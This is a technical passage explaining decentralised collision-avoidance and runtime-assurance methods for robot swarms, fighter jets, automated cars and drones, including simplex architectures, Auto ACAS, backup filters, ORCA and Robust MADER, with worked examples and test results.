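In the 2022 version, the decision module predicts each barrier function over the next time step, assuming the agent follows the advanced controller's proposed command and its neighbours give the worst commands they could. If any function could become negative, the baseline controller takes over. The advanced controller regains control only if every function would stay positive for several steps, even with the worst possible commands from all the agents, including the agent itself.

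Suppose the two robots on a line have a top speed of 2.5 metres per second and their decision modules run every tenth of a second. The gap can shrink by at most half a metre in one step, so an advanced controller that commands full speed loses control when $h$ drops below 0.5 metres. If the return rule checks two steps ahead, control returns when $h$ exceeds 1 metre. The advanced controller does not have to respect the half share while it is in charge, so the split restricts the robots only when they are close to danger.

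By the safety theorem, a group that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. The proof covers any two neighbours over a single time step. If at least one of them is under its advanced controller, its decision module has just checked that the pair will remain recoverable whatever the other does. If both are under their baseline controllers, the two halves add up to the pair condition. Either way, the pair is recoverable after the step. Since this holds for every pair, the whole group is recoverable, and the same argument applies to every later step.

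### Flocks, rovers and a microgrid

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture only in simulation, mainly on a flock of 15 robots. The advanced controller followed Craig Reynolds's 1987 flocking rules, under which each robot avoids crowding its neighbours, moves towards their centre and matches their average velocity. These rules do not guarantee that robots stay far enough apart. Without the architecture, over 100 runs of 50 seconds from random starting positions, only the last 8 seconds were free of violations in every run. With the architecture added, no two robots came too close in any run, and the baseline controllers were in charge only 3.44% of the time.

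The other tests provide less evidence. In *Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues sent eight agents past three box-shaped obstacles to a target in a single run. There were no collisions, and the baseline controllers had control for 7.8% of the time. The rover test used four rovers in 2020 and eight in 2022. Its advanced controller drove each rover to its next waypoint without accounting for the other rovers. The waypoints put the rovers on collision courses, and the architecture kept them apart.

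The microgrid was a small power network of six nodes, cut off from the main grid. Four of the nodes had inverters, which are electronic devices that feed power into the network. During the two simulated seconds, voltages went outside their limits without the architecture and stayed within them with it. However, each voltage limit applies to a single node, so this experiment tests the switching but not the splitting of pair conditions.

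### What the guarantee depends on

Every agent has to run a guard, as the example of two robots on a line showed. The decision module allows for the worst a neighbour could do, but only one step ahead. Once the baseline controller takes over, the agent relies on its neighbours to run their own guards.

The guards need not be identical, however. Wang and colleagues proved that a pair of robots stays safe even if the two use different rates in the barrier rule. If one robot on the line uses a rate of 1 per second and the other a rate of 3, their allowances are 1 and 3 metres per second. These add up to 4, the same total as with a shared rate of 2, so the gap still never falls below a metre. Wang and colleagues suggest using different rates to give some robots priority, as traffic does for an ambulance. They also proved that the pair stays safe if a robot underestimates how hard its neighbour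 can brake, so it can start with a cautious guess and raise it after watching the neighbour move.

The theorem assumes accurate sensing. If both robots on the line overestimate the gap by 20 centimetres, they can end up 80 centimetres apart instead of a metre, so designers need to add a margin for such errors. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) takes a more systematic approach, requiring each pair condition to hold with a specified probability. The robots either know their shares in advance or agree on them locally.

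Sensors also have to reach far enough. For agents with top speed $v$ and a time step $\eta$, the 2022 version requires a range of more than

$$2v\eta + \frac{v^2}{a} + d.$$

This covers the distance two agents close in one step when approaching each other at top speed, the distance they then need to brake, and the minimum gap. The flock of 15 had a range of 4 and needed 3.75. The eight agents in the 3D test also had a range of 4, but their time step was twice as long, so by this formula they needed 4.25. The 3D paper used a weaker condition, which assumes a closing speed of only $v$, although two agents can close at $2v$. Its run had no collisions, but the range was slightly too short for the guarantee to apply.

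The 2020 version described simultaneous updates as a simplification that could be relaxed, but the 2022 version calls them necessary, because both agents must meet their halves at the same time. Even with simultaneous updates, the halves are only guaranteed to add up at the instant of the calculation. They may no longer add up later in the time step, while the robots hold their commands.

### When an agent has no permitted action

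The most troublesome assumption is that the baseline controller can always find an action that satisfies all its limits. A robot moving fast between two others may have to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more to satisfy its half of the condition with the robot ahead, but at no more than 2 metres per second squared to satisfy its half with the robot behind. No action satisfies both, even if the three robots together could easily avoid a collision because the one behind has room to slow down.

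The 2020 theorem did not mention this case. The 2022 theorem holds only if a solution exists whenever the baseline controller is in charge, and Mehmood and colleagues also added a switching rule to make that more likely. The decision module calculates how far it could tighten all of the agent's limits by the same amount before no action was left. If this amount is below a threshold, the baseline controller takes over early, while there is still room to act. They tested the rule on a flock of 30 robots spread over the same area as the flock of 15:

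| Switching rule | Runs with a collision (of 100) | Baseline-controller states with no solution | Time under baseline controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 0.0196% | 4.79% |
| Early switching, threshold 15 | 1 | 0.0005% | 6.80% |
| Early switching, threshold 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.38% |

Under the original rule, the baseline controller failed to find a solution in only about one state in 5,000, yet this caused collisions in more than a quarter of the runs. Early switching solved the problem for this flock with a modest drawback, but there is no proof that it always will. Mehmood and colleagues note that the problem can also arise because the baseline controller is too weak, for example when robots crowd into a small region.

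The problem is far more common among less agile vehicles. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated groups of 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a square about 5 metres wide. These vehicles could accelerate only in the direction they were facing, whereas the flocking robots could accelerate in any direction. Each vehicle had a safety filter that enforced its own shares. With equal shares, at least one vehicle had no permitted action in about half of all control steps. For identical vehicles, the figure rose from 27% in groups of 6 to 69% in groups of 12.

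Sah and Keshavan proved that two vehicles can divide their shared safety condition in any proportion and stay safe, provided the shares add up to one and each vehicle meets its own. The shares can change at every step, so Sah and Keshavan recalculated them continually, shifting responsibility from vehicles with little room to vehicles with more. In groups of vehicles with differing acceleration limits, this reduced the steps without a solution from 51% to 6.2%, close to the 5.6% of a fully central filter. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. Shares weighted by each vehicle's capability, which are closer to what Wang and colleagues proposed, did no better than equal shares, with violations in 121 runs.

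This improvement gives up some of the independence that motivated the split. Each vehicle still chooses its own action, but a central program must use the state of the whole group to calculate the shares and then broadcast them. Even the best shares rule out some safe combinations of actions. For example, the rear robot on the line could safely drive at 3 metres per second while the front one drove away, but no division of the limit permits this. In a crowd, such a combination may be the only way out.

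An agent with no permitted actions left still has to do something. Mehmood and colleagues' robots apply zero acceleration. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty*, robots brake to a standstill, which can end in deadlock.

### Checking one plan for everybody

The Black-Box Simplex Architecture avoids splitting conditions by checking a plan for the whole group. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed it for cases where nobody can verify the baseline controller beforehand. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.)

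The decision module always holds a stored fallback plan that it has already found to be safe indefinitely. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module simulates the combined plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

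If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan. Safety therefore does not depend on either controller, provided that the decision module is correct, the model of the system is accurate and the initial plan is safe, such as robots standing still or aircraft flying in separate circles.

For a group of robots, a plan passes if every pair keeps its distance throughout and the straight paths the robots finish on do not cross. This avoids the drawback of the half split in the two-robot example. If the rear robot drives at 3 metres per second for one step while the front one drives away at 1, and both then stop, the plan is obviously safe when the two robots are considered together.

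In the most telling experiment, simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller was a set of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for large uncrewed aircraft that was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft each applied the controller to both of the others, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near-collision. When the decision module checked plans against a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a closest pass of 1,500.5 feet, and formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

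Most of this arrangement is centralised. It has one decision module and one stored plan, which contains every agent's commands. In the robot experiments, a single optimiser also computes both controllers' commands for the whole group. The F-16s are less centralised because each aircraft runs its own avoidance logic, but checking a plan still means simulating all of them together. In principle, only the last step could be local, with each agent carrying out its own part of an accepted plan.

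Central checking takes time. The researchers' laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it handled 15 aircraft one after another, checking a minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft choose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. When checks are late, the system remains safe but stays on its fallback plan.

The original design also makes every agent fall back whenever the joint plan fails, even if only two are in conflict. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, changed this with a method they call command blending. When a new plan fails, the decision module replaces one agent's commands with those from the stored plan and checks the result again. It continues, one agent at a time, until a mixture passes. In the worst case it ends up with the complete stored plan, which is safe.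 The robots in their test had to cross a circle, and the table gives the average share that reached their destinations over 20 runs:

| Robots in the group | All fall back together | Command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

When all the robots fell back together, larger groups repeatedly retreated, resumed and retreated again without getting across. Blending let most of the robots continue while a few gave way. The decision module has to run a new check on every mixture because the new plan and the stored plan are each designed for all the robots to follow together. A robot that returns to its stored commands can collide with one still following the new plan, and the module can detect this only because it has both robots' commands.

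## What happens when several agents switch to their fallbacks at the same moment?

Fighter aircraft in mock combat have no central computer to check their plans together, and their pilots may turn towards each other at any moment. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), which American and Swedish engineers began developing in 2001, was an early solution to this problem. It makes the aircraft switch at the same moment to escape manoeuvres that their computers have already checked against one another.

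### Fighters that reserve their escape routes

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had already developed the kind of automatic pull-up that later saved the F-16 over Arizona, and it wanted an equivalent for collisions in the air. Swihart, Griffin and colleagues (2003) explain in *A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions* why automating TCAS would not work. TCAS operates at distances of many miles, so an automated version would rule out close formation flying, and software that takes control of an aircraft needs more testing than software that advises its pilots. The new system, Auto ACAS, had to leave control with the pilot until it was too late for the pilot to react.

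*Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Sundqvist and Persson, 2002) describes how each aircraft's computer calculates the escape path the aircraft would fly if the system took over now, instead of trying to predict where the pilot is going. The escape path is far more predictable because the flight controls would fly it in a fixed way. The computer then claims the space along this path, with a margin for the wingspan, navigation errors and prediction errors. Each aircraft continuously broadcasts its escape path and the size of its margin.

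Every computer compares the claimed spaces at each moment along the escapes. While the spaces are far enough apart, all the aircraft can still escape, so the computer stores the current escape and leaves the pilot in control. When the spaces are about to meet, it flies the stored escape. The computers choose escape directions that maximize the smallest distance between any two aircraft, which also delays the takeover as long as possible.

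Unlike the two cars, which treated each other as walls, the aircraft check their escapes against each other. The check is valid only if both aircraft fly their escapes, so falling back at the same moment is part of the plan.

In a simulated head-on encounter, both aircraft flew at Mach 0.8, about 260 metres per second. The collision-avoidance system took over when they were 1,050 metres apart, two seconds before impact. In a two-second manoeuvre, one aircraft rolled by 110 degrees and the other by 84, and they missed each other by 69 metres. On crossing courses, the system took over at 770 metres and the aircraft missed by 44 metres. When the pilots would have missed by more than 45 metres anyway, the system did not intervene.

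Such timing leaves little room for slow messages. Data took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to pass between computers, and each aircraft covers nearly 80 metres in 0.3 seconds. The designers therefore started every broadcast escape with a 0.3-second forecast of the aircraft's current flight and added a time stamp, so all the computers compared positions for the same instant. If messages from an aircraft stopped, the others enlarged its claimed space. Close to a takeover, each computer also limited how much it could change its escape direction. This made the escape slightly worse but kept the last copy received by the other aircraft roughly correct.

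The system switches itself off for aircraft flying so close together that their position errors overlap, because it might steer them into each other. Other aircraft then do all the manoeuvring, on the assumption that the formation will fly straight on.

### From simulator to flight test

In June 2002, eight pilots flew 150 simulator runs, and Auto ACAS prevented every collision. The first flight with two real F-16s took place on 7 August 2003. The aircraft approached each other repeatedly, and the system activated every time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*.

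The complete flight-test record is less impressive, with 343 successful runs out of 586, according to Flight International's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance*. The success rate was 59% when the second aircraft was an imaginary F-16 whose data was broadcast by a computer on the ground, and 38% when both aircraft were real. The test team said that the system always prevented a collision, though often with about 100 feet (30 metres) to spare instead of the intended 200. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the system prevents them, because the pilots always aimed to pass at least 200 feet apart. The system also sometimes handed back control while the aircraft was upside down or pointing steeply at the ground.

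In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) list the problems as data link failures, manoeuvres that pilots disliked, and encounters that changed too quickly for the system. In their redesign, each aircraft has nine possible manoeuvres and offers three of them at a time. Seven combine a roll with a hard pull, one pushes the nose down, and one continues whatever the pilot was doing. In a nearly head-on encounter, the computer considers only banks to the right, the same convention that would have saved the two drones.

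Each computer then scores every combination of the offered manoeuvres by how far apart it would keep the aircraft. Four aircraft with three manoeuvres each have $3^4 = 81$ combinations. No aircraft is in charge, but all the computers should reach the same answer because they score the same data. Late or missing messages can make them disagree. If they chose again in every processing cycle, the delays could put them out of step, much as the two quadcopters kept changing altitude together. The redesigned system therefore chooses only periodically, and between choices it only updates the paths of the manoeuvres already offered.

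The system also makes a last check at the moment of takeover, when the claimed spaces should only just touch. If they already overlap, the chosen escapes may be a bad combination, so it does not act. This leaves the pilots unprotected when coordination has failed, but avoiding harm took priority, as it did in the ground system.

Test pilots flew the redesigned system in 2013, including while flying in formation and rejoining one, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing*. A version combined with the ground system passed its flight tests in 2017, but AFRL reported that it could not enter service because no suitable data link was both fast enough and encrypted. The ground system, which doesn't need to coordinate with another aircraft, has been on F-16s since 2014 and has saved 11 pilots by AFRL's count. Work on the air system has continued, and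 The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025) describes tests of an American and British system on F-35s in California.

The number of agents is another obstacle. Swihart and colleagues warned that sharing data in this way works for fairly small groups but not for swarms. Ten aircraft with three manoeuvres each would have 59,049 combinations to score. Treating all the agents as one large system has a similar drawback. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, describes a 2022 flight experiment that took this approach with two drones, and the single calculation covering both already involved eight variables.

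### A fallback that does not depend on anyone else

The combinations disappear if each agent has only one fallback and the other agents know what it is. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) use this idea in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* to build their Backup-Horizon filter, a safety filter for driverless cars that share their positions, motion and planned routes by radio.

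Each car's fallback is to brake as hard as it can until it stops, while steering along the middle of its route. This manoeuvre depends only on the car's own state and route, so any other car that receives this information can calculate the whole manoeuvre, and the two cars don't need to negotiate.

At each step, a tenth of a second, a car simulates its own fallback and those of its neighbours until everyone has stopped. For each neighbour it finds the smallest gap that would occur between the two cars along the way. Let $B$ be that gap minus the required clearance, which is 10 centimetres in the tests. If $B$ is zero or more, both cars can brake safely. The filter then limits how fast $B$ may shrink:

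$$B_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\lambda)\,B_{\text{now}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $B$ is 2 metres and $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, $B$ must still be at least 1 metre after the next step. The same rule keeps each car away from the edges of its lane.

Many earlier filters look only a step or two ahead. A car approaching a stationary one can therefore satisfy the filter at full speed while the gap is large. By the time the filter requires braking, the car may need more distance to stop than it has left. It then has no permitted action, which is the problem Sah and Keshavan's vehicles had.

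The Backup-Horizon filter always has a permitted action because the fallback itself is permitted. If all the cars start braking, they follow the paths that the filter has just simulated. After one step, only the rest of those paths remains, and the smallest gap over the rest cannot be smaller than the smallest gap over the whole. So $B$ does not fall for any pair, and the safety conditions for different neighbours cannot conflict.

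### Dividing the spare distance

Cars that always braked would never arrive, so they must be able to depart from their braking paths. The filter works out how much they can depart and divides it between them. Let $d_t$ be the gap that two cars would have $t$ steps from now if both braked, and $\varepsilon$ the required clearance. The distance they can spare is

$$\eta_t = d_t - \varepsilon - (1-\lambda)B.$$

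Each car $i$ has a responsibility share $\rho_i$, a fraction of this distance, and the two shares add up to one. Car $i$ may come up to $\rho_i\eta_t$ closer to the other car than its braking path would take it. Together the two cars use at most $\eta_t$, which leaves at least the clearance plus $(1-\lambda)B$, as the rule for $B$ requires.

The proof works for any such division, as Sah and Keshavan's did. Xu and colleagues give the larger share to the car that has the other ahead of it:

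$$\rho_i = \frac{f_i + \ell}{f_i + f_j + 2\ell},$$

where $f_i$ is how far ahead of car $i$ the other car is (zero if it is not ahead), and $\ell$ is a car length of 4.6 metres. A car following 20 metres behind another gets 84% and the leader 16%. With $B = 2$ metres and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cars can spare 1 metre at the point where their braking paths come closest, so the follower gets 84 centimetres of it and the leader 16. An equal split would waste half a metre on a leader that is driving away.

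A car that falls back follows its own braking path exactly, so it uses none of its share of the spare distance. Whether one car stops while the others continue or all of them stop together, every pair remains safe as long as each car keeps within its share. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture has to simulate each combination of braking and continuing cars separately, but here the division of the spare distance covers them all in advance.

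### Why two halves can fail to make a whole

An earlier decentralised backup method allowed each of two agents half of the permitted loss of distance between them. As with other half splits, the combined loss may exceed the limit within a time step. In this method, that can happen because each agent compares its own new path with the other's braking path, although the other may be about to leave that path too.

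Suppose two cars' braking paths would leave them 3 metres apart, one to the west and one to the east, and the rule allows this distance to shrink to 2 metres. Each car may therefore cause a loss of half a metre. For simplicity, treat the cars as points and let them move much further than they could in a tenth of a second. The western car considers ending up 1.5 metres further east and 2 metres further north. Its distance from the place where the eastern car would stop is

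$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} = 2.5 \text{ metres}.$$

This is a loss of exactly half a metre, so the move passes. The eastern car checks the mirror-image move, 1.5 metres west and 2 metres north, and gets the same result. Both cars move and arrive at the same point.

This is the same failure as the collision of the two drones that both dodged north. Each car's calculation counted its own sidestep as extra distance, but the sidesteps cancelled out. The Backup-Horizon filter ignores sidesteps because it measures both cars' movements only along a line fixed beforehand, here the east–west line. With equal shares, each car could move only half a metre along that line, so the filter would reject both moves. It would also reject them if one car went north and the other south, although the cars would then end up 4 metres apart. Xu and colleagues accept this loss so that the cars don't have to exchange planned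 actions.

### Sixty runs on two junctions

Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of a roundabout and a crossroads in Aachen, Germany. Learned driving programs controlled 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the crossroads. The researchers chose ten programs from early in training, when they still drove fast and crashed often. They ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute each time. A run lost its guarantee if $B$ became negative at any point, whether for another car or for the edge of the lane.

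| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Computing time per step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| Same distances, looking only one step ahead | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 8.0 |
| Earlier backup method | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Backup-Horizon with half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| Simple replacement | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 12.3 |
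| Backup-Horizon, central | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 |
| Backup-Horizon, decentralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 |

An agent-step is one car for one time step. Simple replacement applies the full fallback whenever a proposed action fails the check, as a Simplex decision module would. With 16 cars and ten steps a second, the decentralised filter's rate of 3.3 means about one fallback every two seconds across the roundabout, compared with about ten every second under simple replacement.

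The half split and the earlier backup method caused no collisions, but an hour of simulated traffic is too little to show that they are safe. In the runs that lost the guarantee, $B$ fell as low as −1.21 metres. The simulation predicted that the cars would have crashed if they had all braked at that moment, so the fallback would have failed.

The central filter fell back more than twice as often as the decentralised one, even though it has access to every car's planned action. When a pair fails its check, the central filter makes both cars brake, while under the decentralised filter each car can switch only itself. The central filter also became too slow for real-time use at 20 cars. With 50 cars, the decentralised calculation took only 8 milliseconds on average, because each car checks only the neighbours it could reach before stopping.

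All of this assumes that every vehicle cooperates and that messages about positions and routes arrive reliably and without delay. The assumption about messages is a strong one, since unreliable data links caused trouble in the Auto ACAS flight tests. The proof also assumes that the cars move as the model predicts, and it counts a stationary car as safe even if it blocks the road.

Xu and colleagues compared the filtered programs with human drivers by taking recordings of 1,264 vehicles on the same roundabout and replacing the drivers with programs that had received more training. The median journey fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions. Most of the gain came from entering smaller gaps. The programs were likely to pull out in front of a car more than 1.4 seconds away, while the humans usually waited unless it was at least 3.9 seconds away. Sometimes the car already on the roundabout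 had to brake. Pulling out is safe in that case if the other car has received the message and runs the same filter, but the test included no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians among the cars.

### Backing off by the same amount

Fixed shares let each car decide alone. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which links the decisions. It is meant for teams of robots that brake and turn in different ways. Some can turn on the spot, for example, while others steer like cars and cannot reverse. Each robot has a stopping manoeuvre that suits its own mechanics.

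The filter can blend a robot's fallback with the action its normal controller wants. If $u_i^b$ is the fallback and $u_i^c$ the wanted action, the robot applies

$$u_i = u_i^b + \theta\,(u_i^c - u_i^b).$$

At $\theta = 1$ the robot carries out its planned action, and at $\theta = 0$ it falls back completely. The filter links robots that are less than 3 metres apart. Links form chains, so if A is near B and B is near C, all three belong to one group. The filter starts at $\theta = 1$ and lowers it in small increments until every linked pair could still stop safely after the next time step. The whole group then uses that value.

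The need for a common value is clearest in a queue. Suppose robot A is following B, and B is approaching C. A calculates that it can use $\theta = 0.9$ if B does the same, but B has to slow down for C and uses 0.3. A then closes in on B, which is braking harder than A's check assumed. Each robot had tested a safe pair of actions, but neither had tested the pair they carried out.

Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens by letting each robot choose its own value. In 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots, and 26 of 50 with 30 robots, the combined actions of at least one pair failed the safety test. In these trials the robots lost their safety guarantee but did not necessarily collide. When all the robots used a common value, no pair failed the test. However, the 30 robots then used their full fallback in 8.6% of the steps in which they were near others, compared with 0.7% when they chose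 separately.

The common value kept every pair far enough apart in all 150 trials with teams of 10, 20 and 30 robots. In the largest team, 86% of the robots reached their goals in time. Without the filter, 90% arrived, but robots came too close in 86% of the trials. When the filter wrongly assumed that every robot's fallback was to brake in the same way, robots came too close in 28% of the trials with 30 robots.

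However, one conflict slows every robot in the chain, including those with plenty of room. In a dense crowd, the chain could include nearly every robot. The robots also need to combine their results across the whole group at every step, whereas Xu and colleagues' cars need only one broadcast each.

### Adding up the probability of a collision

When sensors and motion are uncertain, designers can only limit the probability of a collision. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) measures the safety margin in seconds. An agent's fallback starts when the predicted time to a collision falls to a critical value, chosen to leave enough time for the manoeuvre. The fallback ends only when the predicted time to a collision with every other agent is at least twice that value.

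Two agents collide only if they first breach this margin and the fallback then fails. Let $\rho_{ij}$ now stand for the highest probability that agents $i$ and $j$ breach the margin during a mission, and let $p$ be the probability that the fallback works when they do. The probability of a collision between these two agents is then at most $(1-p)\rho_{ij}$, and adding up all the pairs gives

$$P(\text{at least one collision}) \le (1-p)\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}.$$

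Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If each pair has at most a 0.0001 probability of breaching its margin during a mission, the probability that any pair does so is at most 0.019. A fallback that works 90% of the time reduces this limit to 0.0019, or about one mission in 500. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so with the same figures the limit for 200 agents is about 0.2.

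The formula covers groups of any size, but it assumes that fallbacks do not interfere with each other. When an agent evades one neighbour, its manoeuvre must not break the safety condition with any other neighbour, whatever that neighbour does. This assumption is often false in a crowd. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues also note that both agents in a pair switch independently, and that in practice they often need to agree on their fallbacks beforehand. The 90% would have to come from simulations of the agreed manoeuvres. It would also have to cover the whole mission, because the fallback could fail each time a pair breaches its margin.

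A shared cause of failure affects the two parts of the formula differently. The sum remains valid even if many pairs get into trouble together, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The 90% is less certain to hold, because it is the success rate when the margin has already been breached. For example, a faulty position signal could bring two drones too close together and also send them in the wrong direction when they try to escape.

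Suppose a shared fault of this kind causes half of all breaches and always disables the fallback, while the fallback works in 90% of the other breaches. The fallback's overall success rate is then 45%, and the limit rises from 0.0019 to about 0.0105. If the fault causes every breach, the limit returns to 0.019, as if the agents had no fallback. Simulations with working position signals would still give a 90% success rate. The limit also covers only whether any collision happens, and a fault that reaches all 20 agents could cause several at once.

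## How do drones in a swarm avoid one another when messages are late or lost?

Drones that can measure one another's positions and velocities can avoid collisions without exchanging messages, so avoidance does not depend on the radio link. Many such methods build on the velocity obstacle, which Fiorini and Shiller described in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Velocity Obstacles* (1998). A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a drone collide with a neighbour if the neighbour kept its current velocity.

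### The velocity obstacle

Suppose two drones at the same height each have a radius of half a metre. They touch when their centres are 1 metre apart, so drone A can treat itself as a point and drone B as a disc with a radius of 1 metre. A's velocity relative to B, $v_A - v_B$, can be drawn as an arrow starting at A. If the arrow points at the disc, the drones will collide unless one of them changes course. The two lines from A that just graze the disc are the edges of a cone, and every arrow inside the cone leads to a collision. Adding B's velocity to each of these arrows gives the velocities that A must avoid. A then picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

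Suppose the drones are 10 metres apart and fly straight at each other, each at 2 metres per second. Their relative velocity is 4 metres per second, along the middle of the cone. The disc's radius is a tenth of its distance, so the edge of the cone is a tenth of 4, or 0.4 metres per second, from the relative velocity. Drone A can therefore avoid the collision by changing its velocity by 0.4 metres per second, almost all of it sideways.

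B does the same calculation and makes an equal change in the opposite direction. Together they change the relative velocity by 0.8, twice as much as necessary. When they next measure each other's motion, each finds that the other's sidestep is enough by itself, so both turn back to fly straight and are on a collision course again. The drones swing back and forth while the gap closes, for much the same reason that the two quadcopters kept changing altitude together.

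### Making half the correction

Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha eliminated the swinging in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008). In their method, known as RVO, each drone goes only halfway from its current velocity to one outside the cone. In the example, each drone changes its velocity by 0.2 metres per second, for a total of 0.4. The rule also stops the drones from turning back, because it treats A's return to its old course as half of a joint return that would put the pair on a collision course again.

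RVO works if both drones choose to pass on the same side, but it gives no general guarantee in a crowd. *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011) introduced a stricter version called ORCA, for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. Let $u$ be the smallest change that would bring the relative velocity to the edge of the cone, and let $n$ be the direction pointing straight out of the cone there. Drone A may choose any velocity $v$ that satisfies

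$$\left(v - \left(v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u\right)\right)\cdot n \ge 0.$$

A's limit is a straight line parallel to the edge of the cone, passing through the point half of $u$ from A's current velocity in the direction of safety. A must choose a velocity on the far side of this line. B follows the same rule with $-u$ and $-n$. This is a pair condition with equal responsibility shares, so the two halves again add up to $u$ and move the relative velocity out of the cone.

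In an exact head-on encounter, both edges of the cone are equally close, so the drones still need a convention such as turning right. ORCA also ignores collisions more than a chosen time away, which cuts off the tip of the cone and lets drones approach each other slowly.

Each extra neighbour adds another limit on the drone's velocity, bounded by a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The drone takes the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one. In a dense crowd, there may be no permitted velocity. ORCA then picks the velocity that breaks the limits by the smallest amount, and it no longer guarantees that the drones will avoid collisions.

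The guarantee also assumes that drones measure positions, velocities and sizes exactly, can change velocity instantly, and all follow the same rule. A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can move sideways, so designers add a safety margin. A drone avoiding a bird, or another drone that doesn't use ORCA, has to make the whole correction itself instead of half.

In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) point out that message-free methods are less common on drones than on ground robots, mainly because sensing other agents in three dimensions is harder. These methods also have to use a neighbour's past and present motion to guess where it is going. A drone that receives its neighbour's planned trajectory can use space that a guess would have ruled out.

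### Planning around announced trajectories

*MADER* (Tordesillas and How, 2020) presents a planner in which drones share their trajectories and each drone can plan at any time, without a central computer or synchronized planning steps. The Distributed Simplex Architecture, by contrast, needs simultaneous updates. In MADER, a drone looks for a new trajectory that avoids every trajectory the others have committed to. It encloses each piece of its curve in a small tetrahedron and looks for a plane that separates the tetrahedron from the space another drone will occupy at that time. This method covers the whole curve, whereas a test at sample points could miss a collision that occurs between two of those points.

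While one drone is calculating a trajectory, another may commit to a new one. The first drone therefore checks its result against any trajectories it received during the calculation, and commits only if no more arrived during that check. Tordesillas and How simulated 32 drones using this method among dozens of fixed and moving obstacles.

The scheme assumes that messages arrive without delay. Suppose drone A commits to a trajectory through a gap and its message takes 100 milliseconds to reach drone B. If B finishes its own checks 50 milliseconds after A commits, it finds no conflict and commits to a trajectory through the same gap. The drones are now on a collision course even though both followed the procedure.

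### Announce, wait, then commit

Robust MADER, developed by Kondo and colleagues with Tordesillas and How, adds a waiting period before a drone commits:

1. The drone calculates a new trajectory while flying its committed one.
2. It checks the new trajectory against everything it has received.
3. If the trajectory passes, the drone announces it but does not fly it yet.
4. It waits for a set time, checking the trajectory against each message that arrives.
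5. If it finds a conflict, it discards the new trajectory and keeps the committed one. If it finds none, it commits to the new one. In both cases, it tells the others which trajectory it is flying.

The waiting time must be at least as long as the longest message delay. Suppose messages take 100 milliseconds and drones wait 125. Drone A announces a trajectory through a gap, and drone B announces a conflicting one 40 milliseconds later. A's announcement reaches B 100 milliseconds after it was sent, while B is still waiting, so B discards its plan. B's announcement reaches A 140 milliseconds after A's own announcement. By then A has stopped waiting and committed to its plan, which is safe because B has discarded the conflicting one.

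If B had announced only 20 milliseconds after A, its message would have reached A after 120 milliseconds, and both drones would have discarded their plans. This causes a delay but is also safe, because the trajectories they are already flying do not conflict.

Kondo and colleagues prove the general result by checking 12 combinations of when one drone announces and when the other receives. It holds mainly because the drone that announces second always receives the first one's message before its own wait ends, so at least one of the two notices the conflict in time. This is true of every pair, so it covers the whole swarm.

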